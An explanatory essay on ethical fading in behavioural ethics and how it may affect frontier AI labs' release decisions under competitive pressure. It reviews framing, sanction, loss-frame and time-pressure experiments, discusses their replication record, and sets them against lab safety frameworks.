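# Ethical fading in frontier AI release decisions under competitive pressure

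## What ethical fading is and how an AI release is decided

Ethical fading occurs when a person deciding something loses sight of its ethical features because other features, such as profit or winning, take up their attention. The psychologists Tenbrunsel and Messick named it in *Ethical Fading* (2004). The idea belongs to behavioural ethics, which studies how people act when a choice has a moral side, rather than how they ought to act. Researchers have since used it to explain lying in negotiations, the sale of unsafe cars and professional investors' trust in Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund.

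Frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, regularly have to decide whether and when to release a model while rivals are close behind. This decision looks prone to ethical fading because the gain from releasing first is easy to measure, while the possible harm is uncertain and would fall mostly on people outside the company. But a company can also release a dangerous model while fully aware of the ethical stakes, so a risky release is not in itself evidence of fading.

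### The theory and its four enablers

People want to serve their own interests and still think of themselves as decent. Tenbrunsel and Messick argued that self-deception lets them do both. A manager who never sees a choice as an ethical one can take the profitable option and feel that no principle was at stake. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel argue in *Blind Spots* (2011) that the more usual account, in which executives see the conflict, weigh ethics against profit and sometimes pick profit, is incomplete. They conclude that training people to resolve ethical dilemmas does little good if they fail to recognise a dilemma when it arises.

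In the 2004 account, something in a person's surroundings, such as a monitoring system, prompts self-deception. Self-deception then affects whether the person frames a decision as a business matter of costs and advantage or an ethical matter of right and wrong, and the person behaves according to that frame. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) adds that a person's values do not prevent this. A negotiator may prize honesty and still not apply it, because nothing in the frame makes it seem relevant.

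Tenbrunsel and Messick named four "enablers" that make the self-deception easier. One is euphemism. Firms call layoffs "right sizing" and armies call killing civilians "collateral damage", terms that don't mention the people who get hurt.

Gradual slippage happens in two ways. People get used to making exceptions, so the tenth troubles them less than the first. They also compare each shortcut with the one before, so if last month's was acceptable and this month's is barely different, they conclude that this month's is acceptable too.

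People can shift responsibility away from themselves by misjudging what caused a harm. They look for a guilty individual and overlook the surrounding system, or they settle on whichever cause spares them. They also judge harms they allowed more leniently than harms they caused. This matters for AI companies because much of what can go wrong in a release is an omission, such as a test that nobody ran.

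The remaining enabler is a self-centred view. Even when people sincerely try to imagine how a decision affects others, they can only start from their own position, so they misjudge the harm to strangers without any ill will.

The paper was theoretical. It gathered earlier findings, including an experiment by Tenbrunsel and Messick on how monitoring shifts people from an ethical to a business frame, but it did not test the four enablers together.

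### Bounded ethicality and the three phases

Ethical fading is one process within bounded ethicality, the wider tendency of people to act against their own values, in predictable ways, without noticing. Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji (2005), in *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, modelled the phrase on Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the observation that human reasoning is limited by time, information and computing power. They added that people are also motivated to keep seeing themselves as moral, competent and deserving. People who are sure they have these qualities, which would make them immune to a conflict of interest, do not look for one.

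Two findings in their review are relevant to companies that assess their own safety. In five studies, about 85% of participants rated themselves more objective than their average peer. In separate research on environmental attitudes, people overrated themselves on vague qualities such as concern and awareness, but were more realistic about behavior that somebody could check, such as recycling or using energy-saving light bulbs.

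Tenbrunsel and colleagues later described how ethical fading unfolds over time. As Rees and colleagues summarise it, people who think ahead to a decision consult a "should self", which cares about principles, and predict that they will behave well. When they act, a "want self" takes over, and ethical considerations fade as they focus on what makes sense right now. Afterwards the "should self" returns, and they remember having acted more in line with their values than they did.

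A study of job interviews by Woodzicka and LaFrance is the standard illustration of the gap between prediction and action. The University of Notre Dame's *We're not as ethical as we think we are* reports that when participants imagined an interviewer asking a young woman whether she had a boyfriend and whether people found her desirable, 68% predicted that they would refuse to answer. In the real situation nobody refused, and 52% ignored the harassment and answered. This large gap is weak evidence for fading in particular, because the participants were the targets of the misconduct, and a candidate who knows a question is improper may still answer it for fear of losing the job.

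People can also behave more ethically than they predict. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave some people a chance to cheat on a maths task and asked others to predict what they would do in that situation. Those given the chance cheated less than the others predicted they would themselves, a difference the study attributed to emotions that people underestimate in advance. The recollection phase has firmer support. Stanley and De Brigard (2019) report in a review that people tend to forget the details of their own transgressions but not of their good deeds.

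### What fading is not

The psychologist Albert Bandura described moral disengagement as a set of eight ways in which people excuse conduct that their own standards condemn. They may claim a higher purpose, compare themselves with somebody worse, or spread responsibility over so many people that nobody feels responsible. *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability* (Codreanu, 2026) says that in fading a person never perceives the moral issue, while disengagement begins after the person has perceived it. It also calls fading a logical precondition of disengagement, which is hard to reconcile with those definitions, since someone who never saw an issue has nothing to excuse. Disengagement may often come first. *Ethical Blindness* (Palazzo, Krings and Hoffrage, 2011) describes people who sense at the start that something is wrong, then gradually become less uneasy until they no longer see the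 problem.

Real cases tend to be mixed. Rees and colleagues offer Madoff's fund as an example of fading, yet the trader they quote recalls that everyone knew the steady returns were statistically impossible, wondered how Madoff managed it, and then stopped wondering. Moore's term "motivated attention", from *Always the hero to ourselves* (2016), describes this better. People avoid what they would rather not learn, or keep asking until they get the answer they want. Moore gives the example of senior officials at Hewlett-Packard, who kept asking the legal department about a dubious way of obtaining board members' phone records until they heard that it was not technically illegal. Moore contrasts this with motivated construal, in which people know what they are doing and redescribe it as harmless or justified.

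People who do wrong deliberately do not need to deceive themselves. Palazzo and colleagues describe the rational wrongdoer as someone who knows right from wrong, compares the incentives and decides that doing wrong is more advantageous. In ethics washing, an organisation advertises ethical commitments that it does not allow to constrain it. The people who arrange this know about the ethical issue, though more junior staff may come to believe the commitments are real.

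It is hard to tell these apart after the event. Palazzo and colleagues treat later shock as a sign of blindness. They cite Dennis Gioia, who asked of his own part in the case of the Ford Pinto, a car with a fire-prone fuel tank, "Why didn't I see the gravity of the problem and its ethical overtones?" Gioia may well have been right that he didn't see it. But the theory itself holds that people remember their own conduct too favorably, and a guilty person would also find it convenient to believe they hadn't seen the problem. This is one reason researchers rely on experiments.

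### Effect sizes and replication

Many experiments in this field compare the average behaviour of two groups, and Cohen's d measures how large the difference is. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) within the groups. If people rate a decision from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation within each group is 20 points, a 4-point gap between the averages gives a d of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, and a 16-point gap gives 0.8, which they call large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the higher group is above the lower group's average at a d of 0.2, and about 79% at 0.8.

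A replication repeats an experiment with new participants. Small studies find large effects by chance more often than large studies do, and journals have tended to prefer striking results, so the first published estimate of an effect is often too high. A small replication can miss a real effect, so one failed replication does not prove that the effect is absent, though several failed large replications come close to proving it.

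### How a frontier lab decides on a release

A release decision is whether to make a model available to the public, to selected users or for the company's own use. It is rarely a plain yes or no, because general release is only one of the possible steps. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate review before internal use.

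Each of the leading labs has a published safety framework that sets out which risks it tests for and what safeguards it requires at each level. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document that lists the main areas of concern: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

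OpenAI's head of preparedness works with research, policy and product teams, runs the capability tests and sets the risk thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence on the model's capabilities and safeguards. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the group judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for revenue, can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision.

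Anthropic's original 2023 framework committed the company to pausing development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A complete rewrite in February 2026 introduced regular Risk Reports, which estimate the risk across all the company's deployed models. According to the change log of Anthropic (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside review of those reports since April, and it has the power to approve the reviewers. Employees have a channel for reporting breaches.

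Much of this depends on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Participants in the environmental research judged themselves too favourably when assessments were similarly subjective.

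Fixed launch dates also reduce the time for testing when training overruns. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That may have been sensible scheduling or the kind of small step Tenbrunsel and Messick described, and the change alone is not enough to tell which.

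A rival's launch makes it harder for a company to wait, because customers can go elsewhere. It can also change the company's rules for release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the three-phase account, a safety framework is a prediction that the "should self" makes at a calmer time, and the "want self" influences the decision at the launch meeting.

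### Unnoticed, outweighed or overruled

When a lab releases a model that it should have held back, the harm may have gone unnoticed, either because nobody considered it or because it had faded so far that it counted for little. The team may instead have considered the harm and decided that the gain outweighed it. Or somebody may have raised the harm but lacked the power to act on it and been overruled.

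An invented case shows how alike these look from outside. A model is ready, and the testers ask for two more weeks. The delay would cost $50 million, but it would also cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point, which lowers the expected harm by $100 million. That is twice the cost of the delay, so a team that weighs everything properly waits.

Now suppose the team talks only about customers and launch slots in the meeting, and unknowingly gives the harm 30% of the weight it should. The benefit of waiting then appears to be $30 million, less than the $50 million cost, so the team releases. Any weight below 50% leads to the same decision, so this can happen even when the team still considers the harm.

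A different team counts the harm in full but believes that 70% of it would come from a rival's model anyway. Delaying would then prevent only $30 million of expected harm, so this team releases too. This is strategic racing, in which a lab understands the risks and releases because of what it expects rivals to do. If the rival reasons the same way, both labs release and together cause harm that each had assumed was inevitable.

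The two causes can also add up. Let *w* be the share of its due weight that a team gives the harm, and *r* the share that it expects a rival to cause regardless. The team waits only if

*w* × (1 − *r*) × $100 million > $50 million.

With *w* at 70% and *r* at zero, waiting is worth $70 million and the team delays. The result is the same with *w* at 100% and *r* at 30%. With *w* at 70% and *r* at 30%, waiting is worth $49 million and the team releases the model. Neither the fading nor the rivalry would have been enough alone to cause the release.

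These cases need different remedies. Where the harm has faded, the team needs a way to give it full weight again, such as a separate estimate by people with no stake in the launch. The racing team has already counted the harm, so a reminder would change nothing. It needs a reason to believe that the rival will also wait, such as an agreement or a rule that binds both companies. In a third version of the meeting, the safety lead weighs the harm correctly and recommends delay, but the executives overrule the recommendation. Better awareness would not have helped there either. Only more authority for the safety lead, or a way to take the decision beyond the executives, would have changed the outcome.

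The racing team's 70% also needs checking. It may be an honest forecast, but it is comforting to believe that somebody else would do it anyway, and a team that wants to launch has a motive to estimate high. A forecast written before the launch date was at stake would help show whether the number was calculated or made up as an excuse. Meeting records help with the other questions to some extent. A rejected recommendation suggests that someone was overruled, and minutes that never mention the harm suggest that nobody noticed it, unless the company's lawyers had advised people not to write it down.

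## How a business frame changes what people notice

If a business frame can hide the ethical side of a decision, people should behave differently when the frame changes, even if the ethical stakes stay the same. Tenbrunsel and Messick tested this in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (1999), five years before they named ethical fading. Their three studies examined how inspections and fines affect cooperation in a social dilemma, where each person gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all act selfishly than if all cooperate.

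### When a weak fine is worse than none

Participants played managers in an industry whose factories polluted the air. The firms had agreed to limit their emissions by running expensive cleaning equipment, and each manager had to decide how closely to follow the agreement. Some participants learned that inspectors might fine a firm that broke the agreement, though the fine was small and the chance of detection low. The others heard nothing about inspections or fines.

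In the first two studies, participants cooperated less under the weak sanction than under no sanction. In the second study, those who faced the sanction were also more likely to see the decision as a business one and less likely to see it as an ethical one.

This is strange in purely financial terms. Suppose running the equipment costs a firm $50,000, the fine for not running it is $100,000, and inspectors catch one offender in ten. The expected fine is $10,000, so a manager who cares only about money breaks the agreement, but that manager would also break it if there were no fine. A weak fine should therefore do a little good or none. Tenbrunsel and Messick's explanation for the harm is that some managers did not treat the agreement as a matter of money until the fine came up.

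They described this as a signalling effect followed by a processing effect. People who hear of inspections and fines take them as a sign that the decision is a business matter. The frame they adopt then determines how they decide. In an ethical frame, they ask whether breaking the agreement would be wrong, and the size of the fine doesn't affect their answer. In a business frame, they compare the cost of complying with the likely penalty, so the strength of the sanction becomes decisive. The third study supported the processing effect by showing that whether people took the strength of the sanction into account depended on their frame.

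Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine.

| Sanction | Managers who see an ethical decision | Cooperation among them | Cooperation among those who see a business decision | Overall cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Weak | 30% | 90% | 30% | 48% |
| Strong | 30% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The weak fine makes business-minded managers slightly more cooperative, but it also leads many more managers to think in business terms, so overall cooperation falls. To offset that shift, the fine would have to raise cooperation among business-minded managers from 20% to 50%. A strong fine changes the frame just as much but still works, because it is large enough to make complying worthwhile on financial grounds alone.

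*Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* presents a different explanation, in which sanctions undermine people's trust in one another. A manager who hears about inspections may conclude that other firms are cheating and see little point in paying for clean air alone. That manager is still aware of the pollution, so the case is closer to strategic racing than to fading. The answers about the type of decision support Tenbrunsel and Messick's account, though a manager who no longer trusted the other firms might also call the decision a business one.

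The later experiments on sanctions described below use other tasks and penalties. None directly replicates the 1999 studies, so the size of the original effect remains uncertain.

### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent was late. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged parents 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time) for coming more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was a fairly cheap way to buy extra care.

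At those six centres, the average number of late pick-ups per week rose from 8 before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. At the four centres without a fine, it stayed between 8 and 10. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but late pick-ups did not fall, averaging almost 19 a week over the last four weeks.

One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra care as a favour they should not abuse, but once there was a charge, they saw it as a service they could buy as often as they liked. This would be a shift from an ethical to a business frame. Gneezy and Rustichini supported this explanation with another experiment. They paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and those who also received a tiny payment for each correct answer did worse than those who received only the flat fee.

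Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve ethics, in which the fine showed parents how lightly lateness would be punished. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, so at first they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Once the fine was introduced, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect. This also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents had learned that the manager was lenient. To explain the same result, the ethical account must also assume that people who have once treated something as a commodity keep doing so. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation.

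*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with ten centres and added records for each family. The managers agreed to let the economist Ariel Rubinstein phone them to verify that the study was real. Lateness rose again at the fined centres and rose further once the fine ended. It increased most among families who had often been late before. Those families probably had the most use for the extra time, so either explanation would predict that they took more of it.

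Fines had the opposite effect in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, where late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month to 96, when the town began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) attributes the drop to how the town introduced the fines. Officials consulted parents and explained the trouble that lateness caused for staff. They also made the fine rise with the length of the delay and the family's income, and they could exclude a child as a last resort. The town made all these changes together and had no comparison group, so it is unclear which mattered. The explanations may have kept parents thinking of lateness as an ethical matter, but the threat of exclusion would also have deterred parents who considered only their own interests.

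In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues turned the Haifa study into a written scenario for online participants. Participants anticipated less lateness when there was a fine, and the researchers did not see the shift in moral concerns that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. People are poor at predicting their own behaviour, as the study of job interviews showed, so this is weak evidence about what real parents would do. But it does count against the ethical explanation, because Metcalf and colleagues looked for the change in people's concerns instead of inferring it from their lateness.

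### Stronger penalties and other prices

Penalties large enough to deter tend to work while they are in place. *What makes a sanction “stick”?* (2012) describes a game in which 84 students played in groups of four. In each round, a player received €4 and could put any part of it into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared out equally. A player who kept all the money was €2.50 better off than one who contributed everything. But in some groups, each of the other three players could fine that player €1, for a total of €3. By Tenbrunsel and Messick's reasoning, this sanction was strong enough to work in a business frame.

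Players contributed an average of €3.18 when they could fine each other, €2.55 when they could only express disapproval, and €0.87 when they could do neither. The experimenters then staged a computer fault that ended both kinds of punishment. Contributions fell by €1.73 in the groups that had used fines and by €0.65 in those that had used disapproval. A business frame that outlasted the fines could explain the larger drop, but so could a loss of trust, and the experimenters measured neither.

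Some evidence also comes from real companies. *Certainty of Punishment* examines wastewater discharges from American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. Where enforcement was weak, making punishment more likely or more severe could be counter-productive. This resembles the 1999 result, in an industry much like the one Tenbrunsel and Messick's participants imagined. But discharge records don't show how managers framed their decisions, and regulators may watch some plants more closely because they already expect trouble there.

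Prices can also encourage deliberate selfishness. Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002), in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, describe an experiment by Blount White in which participants ran companies that drew on a shrinking water supply. Some groups could pay members to close down and stop using water. Blount White expected the payments to make people more aware of the cost of overuse, but groups with this option used more water in the later rounds. One suggested explanation was that people who had paid felt they had bought the right to consume more. Yet participants had noticed the shortage and were exploiting it. They commonly told the experimenters afterwards that they had planned to take as much as possible and then get bought out.

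### The name of the game

A frame can change without any change in payoffs. Rees and colleagues cite an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross that used the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The experimenters told some pairs they were playing the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game", with identical rules and payoffs. Roughly a third of players cooperated under the Wall Street name and two-thirds under the Community name.

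When people who knew the players predicted their choices, they greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name, and the players' reputations did not help predict who would cooperate. This held for American students and for Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions. A company that relies on hiring conscientious people may be making the same mistake.

*A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, by Weber, Kopelman and Messick, describes a similar result from Batson and Moran. Participants cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma when the experimenters presented it as a study of business transactions than when they presented it as a study of social exchange. The difference disappeared when the experimenters led participants to feel strong empathy for the other player. People therefore seem able to overcome the effect of a business label when they have a clear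 picture of the person they might hurt, but the people a release decision might hurt are mostly strangers to those making it.

A game's name may affect players' choices by changing what they expect of each other. Weber and colleagues argue that people in a social dilemma ask themselves what someone like them does in a situation like this, and that the answer depends partly on how others will understand the situation. A player who hears "Wall Street" may expect the other to defect, and so defect to avoid being exploited, while still fully aware of the ethical side of the choice. Researchers could separate this explanation from ethical fading by telling one player what the other has already chosen. If the name still made a difference, fear of the other player's choice could not be the reason.

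### Money cues and bankers

Fines and names are part of the decision that participants face. Some psychologists have made the bolder claim that a passing reminder of money, called a prime, can bring on a business frame even when it has no connection to the decision. In a typical experiment, one group sees pictures of banknotes and the other sees pictures of blank paper, and both then do an apparently unrelated task.

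*Seeing green* (Kouchaki, Smith-Crowe and colleagues, 2013) reported four studies of money cues. Participants who had seen the cues were more likely to adopt a business frame and more likely to intend or commit unethical acts. If this effect were reliable, a revenue chart in a meeting room could affect a release decision.

Related findings have replicated poorly. In 2013 Caruso and colleagues reported that people exposed to money became more supportive of free markets and social inequality. FORRT's *Mere exposure to money increases endorsement of free-market systems and social inequality*, an entry in a register of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this result, and both failed. One of them, by Rohrer and colleagues, repeated four money-priming effects with large samples and found an average Cohen's d of 0.03. At that size, about 51% of the people exposed to money would score above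 the other group's average, compared with 50% if the exposure had no effect. In *Does Money Change Political Views?*, Schuler, Ivanov and Wänke ran seven studies and did not find that exposure to money made people more right-wing.

These replications concerned political attitudes, so they do not directly refute Kouchaki and colleagues. But the research on money priming as a whole has problems. In *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming*, Lodder, Ong and colleagues (2019) combined 246 published and unpublished experiments. They found an average effect of 0.31 in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. They also found signs that studies without an effect were missing, so the true average is probably lower.

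Lodder and colleagues describe how Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks checked for such a bias in one supportive review. The studies in that review had an estimated statistical power of 0.70, meaning a 70% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Even if every effect was real, only about 70% of the results should have been statistically significant, but 85% were. The most likely reasons are that researchers left unsuccessful studies unpublished or tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. *The Effect of Money Priming on Self-Focus in the Imitation-Inhibition Task* adds that two articles on money priming came under suspicion of data fraud.

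Dai (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found a moderate average effect on behaviour across many kinds of primes. That average is weak evidence that money cues work, because large replications of money cues have found almost no effect. Lodder and colleagues found the largest effects in laboratory studies where participants handled money and the researchers measured what they did next. That may be a real exception, but a large preregistered study would need to confirm it.

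*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested whether thinking about their job makes bankers less honest. In the experiment, 128 employees of a large international bank tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with about $20 at stake on each toss. Beforehand, some answered questions about their job and others answered questions about everyday matters such as watching television. Honest reports should average 50% winning tosses. The bankers who had answered everyday questions reported 51.6%, and those who had answered questions about their job reported 58.2%. The researchers found no such effect among people who worked in other industries.

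Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region with 1,282 participants, some from outside banking. They did not find that bankers cheated more when thinking about their profession. Banking culture may differ between countries, and a bank that lets researchers test its staff may be more honest than most. The original result may also have been peculiar to one bank, or due to chance. Whatever the explanation, thinking about their profession does not reliably make bankers cheat more.

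The effect of explicit labels and prices, which people read or hear as part of the decision itself, has held up best, though its direction depends on the size of the penalty and how people understand it. The evidence for subtle cues is too weak to base a policy on. A frontier lab therefore has more reason to examine its decision documents than the pictures in its meeting rooms. If a launch form has fields for the revenue lost with each week of delay and the fine for breaking a safety commitment, but none for who might get hurt, staff will probably treat the release as a cost comparison.

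### Did anyone fail to notice?

Even the stronger experiments mostly show that people acted differently, not that they overlooked anything. People who choose to pollute under a weak fine may not have noticed the harm, or may have noticed it and decided that something else mattered more. Their choice alone doesn't show which, and the same is true of a decision to go ahead with a risky release.

In the coin-toss experiment, a banker who reported heads after seeing tails knew that the report was false. Thinking about the job might have made lying seem more normal or less serious, but it could hardly have stopped the banker from noticing the lie. Even if the result had replicated, it would be better evidence of people giving ethics less weight than of people failing to notice it.

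It is hard to find out what people noticed by asking them. If researchers raise ethics before the decision, they draw attention to what participants are supposed to have missed. If they ask afterwards, the answers are as hard to trust as Gioia's recollection of the Pinto case. Tenbrunsel and Messick's question about the type of decision avoids some of this problem because it does not mention the harm. But a participant may call a choice a business decision because it took place in a company, and still have had the pollution in mind.

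Indirect measures have other drawbacks. In one study, Kouchaki and colleagues had people fill in the missing letters of words. People who produce many business words probably have business on their minds, but they may still be thinking about ethics. Lodder and colleagues left this measure out of their meta-analysis because the task also primed participants with money. Kouchaki and colleagues also argued, from a statistical analysis, that money cues led to unethical conduct by prompting people to adopt a business frame. On its own, such an analysis can show only that the frame and the conduct are correlated, since a person who is inclined to cheat may also prefer to think of the matter as business.

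Awareness is hard to measure, so researchers often use ethical fading after the fact to explain results that have other explanations. In an older experiment by Tenbrunsel, negotiators misrepresented their information more often when they could win $100 than when they could win $1. Some researchers took this as evidence that people consciously weigh the costs and benefits of lying. Rees and colleagues suggest that the larger prize may have made the negotiators focus on themselves and lose sight of the ethical side. The rate of lying can't show which account is right. Research on loss frames, which describe an outcome as something to be lost, has the same problem.

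A more direct test would have participants write down their thoughts as they decide, with no mention of ethics in the instructions. Coders who did not know which frame each participant was given could then count mentions of the harm. Researchers could also give an unannounced memory test to see whether participants in the business frame remembered fewer facts about who would suffer. However, people may leave out thoughts that reflect badly on them, and they may remember facts that played no part in their decision.

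Researchers could instead tell half of the participants about the harm just before they choose. People who had overlooked the harm should then change their minds more often than people who had already considered it and decided the gain was worth it. Batson and Moran's experiment comes close, since empathy for the other player cancelled the effect of the business label. But empathy may have made participants care more about a harm they had already noticed.

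## Loss, deadlines, targets and rivalry in experiments

A frontier lab with rivals close behind has customers it could lose, a launch date to meet, benchmark scores to beat and usually one competitor it watches most closely. Any of these could draw people's attention away from the harm a release might do. Researchers have studied all four pressures, mostly in experiments that compare how often people lie for money when given the chance.

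### Losses

Many psychologists hold that people dislike losing a sum more than they like gaining it, a tendency called loss aversion. If they are right, people should also cheat more readily to avoid a loss than to win the same amount. Kern and Chugh (2009), in *Bounded Ethicality*, tested this by describing one situation, with the same odds, in two ways. Participants in the gain frame read that they had a 25% chance of gaining something, and those in the loss frame read that they had a 75% chance of losing it.

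In the first experiment, 55 students imagined that they wanted to buy a competitor's business and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to hire a consultant to get inside information from the competitor's contacts. The average was 4.66 in the loss frame and 3.77 in the gain frame. Next, 92 part-time business students negotiated in pairs over a family property. The sellers cared about how the new owner would use it, and the buyers secretly represented a developer of high-rise hotels. In the loss frame, 65% of buyers misrepresented the developer's plans, compared with 33% in the gain frame.

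The third experiment added time pressure. Its 93 participants imagined selling a stereo before a trip and rated how likely they were to lie to a buyer about having another offer. Among those told to answer quickly and go with their first instinct, the average rating was 5.46 in the loss frame and 3.88 in the gain frame. The frame made no significant difference among those told to take their time.

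The gap under time pressure is very large (Cohen's d of about 1.0), but it comes from groups of only about 23 people. The statistics are also fragile. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The consultant result narrowly misses that threshold, and the finding that the frame mattered more under time pressure narrowly meets it.

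In *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, Zeif and Yechiam (2025) looked for this effect in seven studies with 3,803 online workers in the United States. Some participants started with a low payment they could add to and others with a high payment they could partly lose, but the same report earned the same total either way. In one task, participants generated random numbers on their own computers and reported whether the average was above 0.5. In others, they marked their own answers to logic questions or were asked to answer a factual question without looking it up.

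| Task | Gain frame | Loss frame | Result without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an average above 0.5, for $0.20 | 60.4% | 64.5% | 50% |
| Reported an average above 0.5, for $1 | 58.7% | 63.2% | 50% |
| Reported an average above 0.5, for $5 | 62.2% | 66.3% | 50% |
| Correct answers claimed, out of 6 | 4.10 | 4.05 | 3.54 |
| Correct answers claimed, out of 15, in two minutes | 6.05 | 5.98 | 1.90 |
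| Gave the answer that a search engine displays | 16.0% | 16.5% | Unknown |

People cheated in every task where the researchers could measure it, and in the two-minute test they claimed about three times as many correct answers as monitored participants achieved. But the frame made almost no difference. The overall effect size (d) was 0.004, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.061 to 0.069, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Even the top of that range is about a third of what researchers usually call a small effect. The loss frame is about four points higher in each of the three random-number rows, but chance could explain that pattern even when the rows are taken together.

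Zeif and Yechiam did not repeat Kern and Chugh's experiments, which used imagined deals and a negotiation. They consider a 2016 study by Grolleau and colleagues the strongest evidence for the effect, but they did not fully copy it either. In that study, people solved number puzzles with up to €30 at stake, and those who stood to lose the money exaggerated their scores far more. But the researchers gave everyone in a room the same frame, and people sitting next to each other reported similar scores, so some of the difference may have come from participants influencing their neighbours.

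Online experiments with small stakes cannot establish how people behave when a company might lose billions. Loss aversion seems to be stronger for large sums and often disappears for a few dollars, so it could be absent from these studies and still affect a board's decisions. Zeif and Yechiam got the same result when they raised the stake from 20 cents to $5, but earlier research had found no loss aversion at $5 either. In an experiment by Cannito and colleagues, the loss frame increased cheating when €20 was at stake, while the gain frame increased it at €2. Zeif and Yechiam's participants had only just been given the money they stood to lose, and people may care more about money they have earned.

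Studies with large imaginary sums have found framing effects more consistently, though Zeif and Yechiam suggest that participants may have been reacting to the thought of ruin. That would be a reaction to the size of the loss, and a lab that could go bankrupt faces a loss that large however its staff describe it, so changing a launch memo from "customers we will lose" to "customers we could gain" is unlikely to help much.

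Even if losses do increase cheating, they may do so without hiding the ethical side of the decision. Under loss aversion, people care more about the money, so it outweighs their scruples. Zeif and Yechiam also discuss "loss attention", which is closer to fading: the prospect of a loss makes people concentrate harder on the task, possibly at the expense of ethics. Loss attention predicts that a loss frame should matter most where effort affects the outcome. Effort did affect the outcome in the logic tests, but the frame made no difference there.

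### Deadlines

Kern and Chugh believed that people in a hurry react automatically to the idea of losing, and that thinking it over removes the effect. The hurry in their experiment was slight. People told to answer quickly took 10.2 seconds on average, and those told to take their time took 13.3. In an additional study of haste alone, 162 people read the consultant scenario after being told to hurry, to take their time, or nothing about time, and the three groups' ethical choices did not differ.

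Experiments have given conflicting results on whether haste alone makes people less honest. Shalvi and colleagues had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. People who had to report quickly were more dishonest as a group, and Shalvi and colleagues concluded that honesty takes time. Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) argued the opposite in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, based on their own experiment. Shalvi and colleagues replied in *Honesty requires time* that an eight-sided die and repeated rolls made the two experiments hard to compare. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues later ran two preregistered replications of one of the original experiments and did not reproduce its result.

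Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, tried to resolve the conflict by combining 73 experiments, with 12,711 participants, that pushed people to decide intuitively. When the victim of a lie was abstract, such as the research budget, pushing people towards intuition raised the odds of lying by 46%. If 25% of people would lie after careful thought, about 33% would lie on intuition. When a lie cost another participant money, pushing people towards intuition had no clear effect overall, but it made them more honest in the most precise experiments.

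This could matter for AI releases, because the people a release might hurt are usually as hard to picture as a research budget. But only 14 of the 73 experiments used time pressure. In another 30, researchers tired participants with demanding tasks or deprived them of sleep or food. The rest used methods such as giving people numbers to memorise or reminding them of times when they had trusted their intuition. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, point out that some of these methods have replicated badly. In the wider literature, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The truth about lies*, found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost every measure of dishonesty they examined.

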